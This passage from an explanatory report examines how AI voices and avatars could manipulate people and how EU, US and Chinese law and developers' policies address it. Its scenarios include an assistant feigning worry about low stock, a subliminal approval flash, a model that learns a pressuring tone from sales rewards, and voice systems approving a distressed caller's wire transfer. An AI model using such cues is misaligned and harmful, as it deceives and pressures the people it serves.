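Methods that depend on a company's logs fail if the operator doesn't want to be monitored. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer. A fraudster who uses one to imitate a frightened grandchild will not log the voice settings or set up a holdout group.

Watermarks offer limited help. Since July 2026, OpenAI has added a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio. It also provides a public tool for detecting the watermark, which can help trace a recording to OpenAI's models. The tool can't identify speech from a model that adds no watermark, and it can't show whether a voice was manipulative.

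Auditors can test any service that is open to the public by calling it, whichever model it runs on. A phone could also analyse incoming calls on the device and warn its owner if an urgent voice asks for money. However, the base-rate problem would apply there too, and people who receive many false warnings learn to ignore them.

Banks can intervene without access to the call, because the fraudster needs a payment. But a bank that used a voice assistant for this might gain little. When a frightened caller requested a wire transfer in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, three of the four systems approved it in all five runs, and OpenAI's system approved it in four.

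## What do laws and developers' own rules require?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans AI systems that manipulate people, whether through words, voice or face, but only where significant harm is likely. Using a persuasive tone of voice to sell someone headphones they don't want would usually not cause that much harm, so it would be left to ordinary consumer law. The Act also requires companies to tell people in the EU when software reads their emotions, but not when a system adjusts its own voice or face to persuade them.

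### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers companies that supply AI systems and those that use them professionally, and it has four elements:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
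3. It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. Significant harm results, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator has to establish all four, with a plausible causal link between them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, recommend reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how authorities are likely to apply the ban.

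The first element is broad. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for people to notice and sounds hidden under other sounds. The European Commission also describes them as influencing people who don't know how the influence works or how it affects their decisions. On that reading, a voice that a customer hears clearly could be subliminal if she doesn't realise it is steering her. Manipulative techniques can include influence that people notice but can't resist, such as background audio that makes them anxious.

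A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended the manipulation. The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban could therefore cover a voice model that learned a pressuring tone because training rewarded sales. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. A company that had never tested its model's tone would struggle to show that it had taken those steps.

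The other elements are harder to meet. Material distortion means a substantial effect on the behaviour of the average member of the group that the system targets or, if the manipulation is personalised, of the individual. An informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few people who talk to an expressive voice would understand the last of these.

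Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission lists several factors for judging whether harm is significant, including how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people are affected. But it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. If a million customers each wasted €10, the harm would therefore probably not meet the threshold.

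### Feigned worry and a flash of approval

This test would raise different problems for the shopping assistant that feigns worry about low stock and the avatar that shows approval for 100 milliseconds.

| Element | Feigned worry when stock is plentiful | Flash of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive, because the claim is false | Subliminal, if viewers can't consciously see it |
| Material distortion | Plausible, if many people buy in a hurry | Doubtful, because an unseen face may have no effect |
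| Impaired informed decision | Likely, because customers are wrong about the stock | Only if the flash influences the choice |
| Significant harm | Unlikely for headphones, possible for a large loan | The same |

If stock really is low, the assistant's words are true and only its worry is fake. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, but it is unclear whether a tone of voice counts as information. A regulator might instead argue that the urgency is manipulative, but would still have to show significant harm.

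The flash closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses brief visual cues to push people into harmful financial decisions. A company that aims to influence customers could meet the second element even without proof that it succeeded. But a flash that doesn't work isn't likely to harm anyone, so a company could try to manipulate people this way and fail without breaking the ban. In this respect the law is closer to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation than to Klenk's.

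Even when a cue works, it may be hard to prove that it persuaded any particular person. In Van Zant and Berger's experiment, 81% of listeners followed a persuasive reading and 76% followed a normal one. If the persuasive reading put nobody off, about one in 16 of the people who followed it did so because of the tone, and nobody could tell which ones. A regulator doesn't have to identify them, because the ban also covers effects that are reasonably likely, but a company could argue that a five-percentage-point difference is a minor influence.

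The best evidence would often be the company's own tests and logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes these easier to obtain in some cases. It puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and order a company to keep data. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, such as an assistant that a shop builds on another company's model.

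The amendments left the ban on manipulation unchanged. They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

Researchers can still study the flash of approval in a laboratory, because the Act exempts scientific research, including research on subliminal stimuli. The Act also exempts product development, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't use that exemption to test the flash on paying customers.

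Other EU laws don't require significant harm. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision. This makes consumer law the more natural way to challenge a false warning about stock. Even accurate information can be misleading under the directive if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Media law offers a precedent for the flash because it bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. That rule is for audiovisual media such as television, so it probably wouldn't cover a private conversation with an avatar.

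An AI companion is more likely than a shopping assistant to meet the AI Act's threshold for a ban. The European Commission's example is an app that imitates human speech and uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, creating a risk of suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover a companion that uses similar features to be more engaging but does not cause unhealthy dependence or other serious harm.

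A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also applies only when significant harm is likely, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, though exploiting it could break the general ban on manipulation.

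### Reading emotions

The AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use voice analysis to monitor whether its staff sound angry, but this ban doesn't cover the customers on the same calls. A language app may infer the emotions of someone who uses it at home, but a school may not require its students to use that feature.

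The Act's explanatory text cites serious doubts about the science of reading emotions, and the Commission's guidelines refer to Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions. But the ban covers workplaces and education because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse, so even a program that read emotions perfectly would be illegal in an ordinary job interview.

The rules cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, typing rhythm or heartbeat. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but just detecting the smile doesn't. A system like PAIR, which estimates feelings from words alone, would therefore be outside the rules. The rules would probably cover a commercial version of Wei and colleagues' chatbot, which inferred people's state from their heart rate and pupil size.

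A speech-to-speech model that has learned to slow down after a hesitant "maybe" is harder to classify. The model may never label the hesitation as doubt, so its developer could argue that it doesn't infer an emotion. But the Act's definition also includes intentions, and a regulator might reply that the model is predicting whether the customer intends to buy. If the developer's argument succeeded, the rules could fail to cover the systems best able to adapt to a customer's voice, while still covering cruder software that labels a voice "sad".

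Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A company could launch an emotion-reading sales assistant before that date and avoid the duties unless it significantly changed the design, though voice products change often.

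Hidden emotion reading can also count as manipulation. The European Commission calls it persuasion if a system openly analyses customers' emotions to give better support, but manipulation if it secretly uses them to offer higher prices when people are most likely to buy. The manipulative system reads emotions and adapts to them, which is what worries people about AI voices, but the ban would still apply only if significant harm were likely.

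### What companies have to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires four kinds of disclosure that matter for voices and faces. These requirements began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

| Who must act | What they must do | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a conversational system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Why it sounds or looks as it does |
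| Company using emotion recognition | Tell the people exposed to it | How the system uses what it infers |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated | Whether the output is persuasive |
| Company publishing a deep fake | Disclose that the content is artificial | Invented faces and voices that resemble nobody |

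Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies must tell people about emotion recognition by the time the system first analyses them. They can do this in writing, aloud or with an icon, according to the law firm Covington's account of a draft of the guidelines. A phone assistant might say, "This call uses software that analyses your mood." The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in its *EU AI Act update* that such a notice doesn't by itself make the analysis lawful.

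The experiments by Salvi and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues suggest that a notice may do little to weaken the influence. A notice is still useful because a customer who knows about the analysis can refuse it or complain.

### Manipulation on a large scale

The AI Act has additional rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the code singles out for assessment, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

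The code covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This could include an avatar that ran a covert election campaign, but not one that made exaggerated claims to sell headphones. The definition is broad enough to include speech and video, but it doesn't mention tone or facial expression, so a developer could assess the risk using text alone.

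### The United States and China

The main federal protection in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general law that bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. This would cover a false claim about how much stock is left, in any tone of voice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

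The Federal Trade Commission's test for unfairness may cover cases that the EU's ban on manipulation would miss. The agency has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a million losses of $10 could count. Customers also can't avoid a flash they don't see. But the agency would have to show that the flash caused the losses.

State laws on companion chatbots address more specific dangers. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and both include rules on telling people that they aren't talking to a human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours of continuous use, while California requires reminders every three hours for users known to be minors. Neither law limits how sad a companion may sound when a user says goodbye. California's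 law exempts bots that only provide customer service, which would exclude many shopping assistants.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in phone calls count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling applies whatever the voice's tone, and it doesn't cover calls that customers make to a company. Courts may interpret the 1991 law differently, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of it.

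In December 2025, China's internet regulator took a more direct approach to emotional AI, publishing draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, including through audio and video. The draft would ban setting "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Companies would have to let users leave easily, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and assess their emotions and dependence on the service. Those assessments could help a company notice someone in distress, but would also give it the information it needs to exploit them.

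### Developers' own thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their policies on persuasion in opposite directions in 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures can restrict what a model does, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness that would trigger new safeguards.

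In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A voice that slightly increased a shop's sales would fall far below both this threshold and the one in the EU's code.

The two companies' published tests mostly do not cover voices and faces. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on manipulation used text conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech in 2024, before it dropped the category, but it did not examine the effect of tone in that test or in its 2026 system card for GPT-Live. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether an avatar's expressions persuade people.

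### Specific rules or general law

There is a good case for relying on general law instead of a special rule on facial and vocal cues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data-protection and platform laws already strictly regulate manipulation that uses personal data or occurs on online platforms. Consumer law covers misleading sales talk whether or not it causes significant harm. *Recital 29*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, also protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising. A special rule would have to distinguish pressure from ordinary expressiveness.

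Such a rule could also restrict the wrong expressions. If a law banned expressions shorter than 200 milliseconds, an avatar could switch to a slower smile, which would be more likely to persuade the viewer.

But general law works best when a company makes a false statement or a customer loses enough money to complain. An AI can use its voice to pressure a hesitant customer while saying only true things. The customer may not notice, and few who did would go to court over a €20 purchase. The company may be the only one with the recordings and sales figures that could reveal a pattern across thousands of calls.

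These problems are a stronger argument for rules about record-keeping and how systems adapt to users than for a list of forbidden expressions. A law could require large providers to keep records of their delivery settings and the results of any tests comparing voices. It could also forbid systems from using signs of distress to time or intensify a sales pitch. A regulator could check compliance with both rules without proving that a particular tone had changed a particular decision. The ban would have to be narrow enough that an assistant could still slow down and speak gently to a frightened caller.

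Hidden flashes are the only cue that would be easy to ban outright. The European Commission mentions a few acceptable uses of subliminal techniques, such as therapy or language learning with the person's consent, and a law could exempt those. Honest companies have no comparable reason to make a shopping avatar show customers something they can't see, so the ban would burden them very little even if the flashes turned out not to work.
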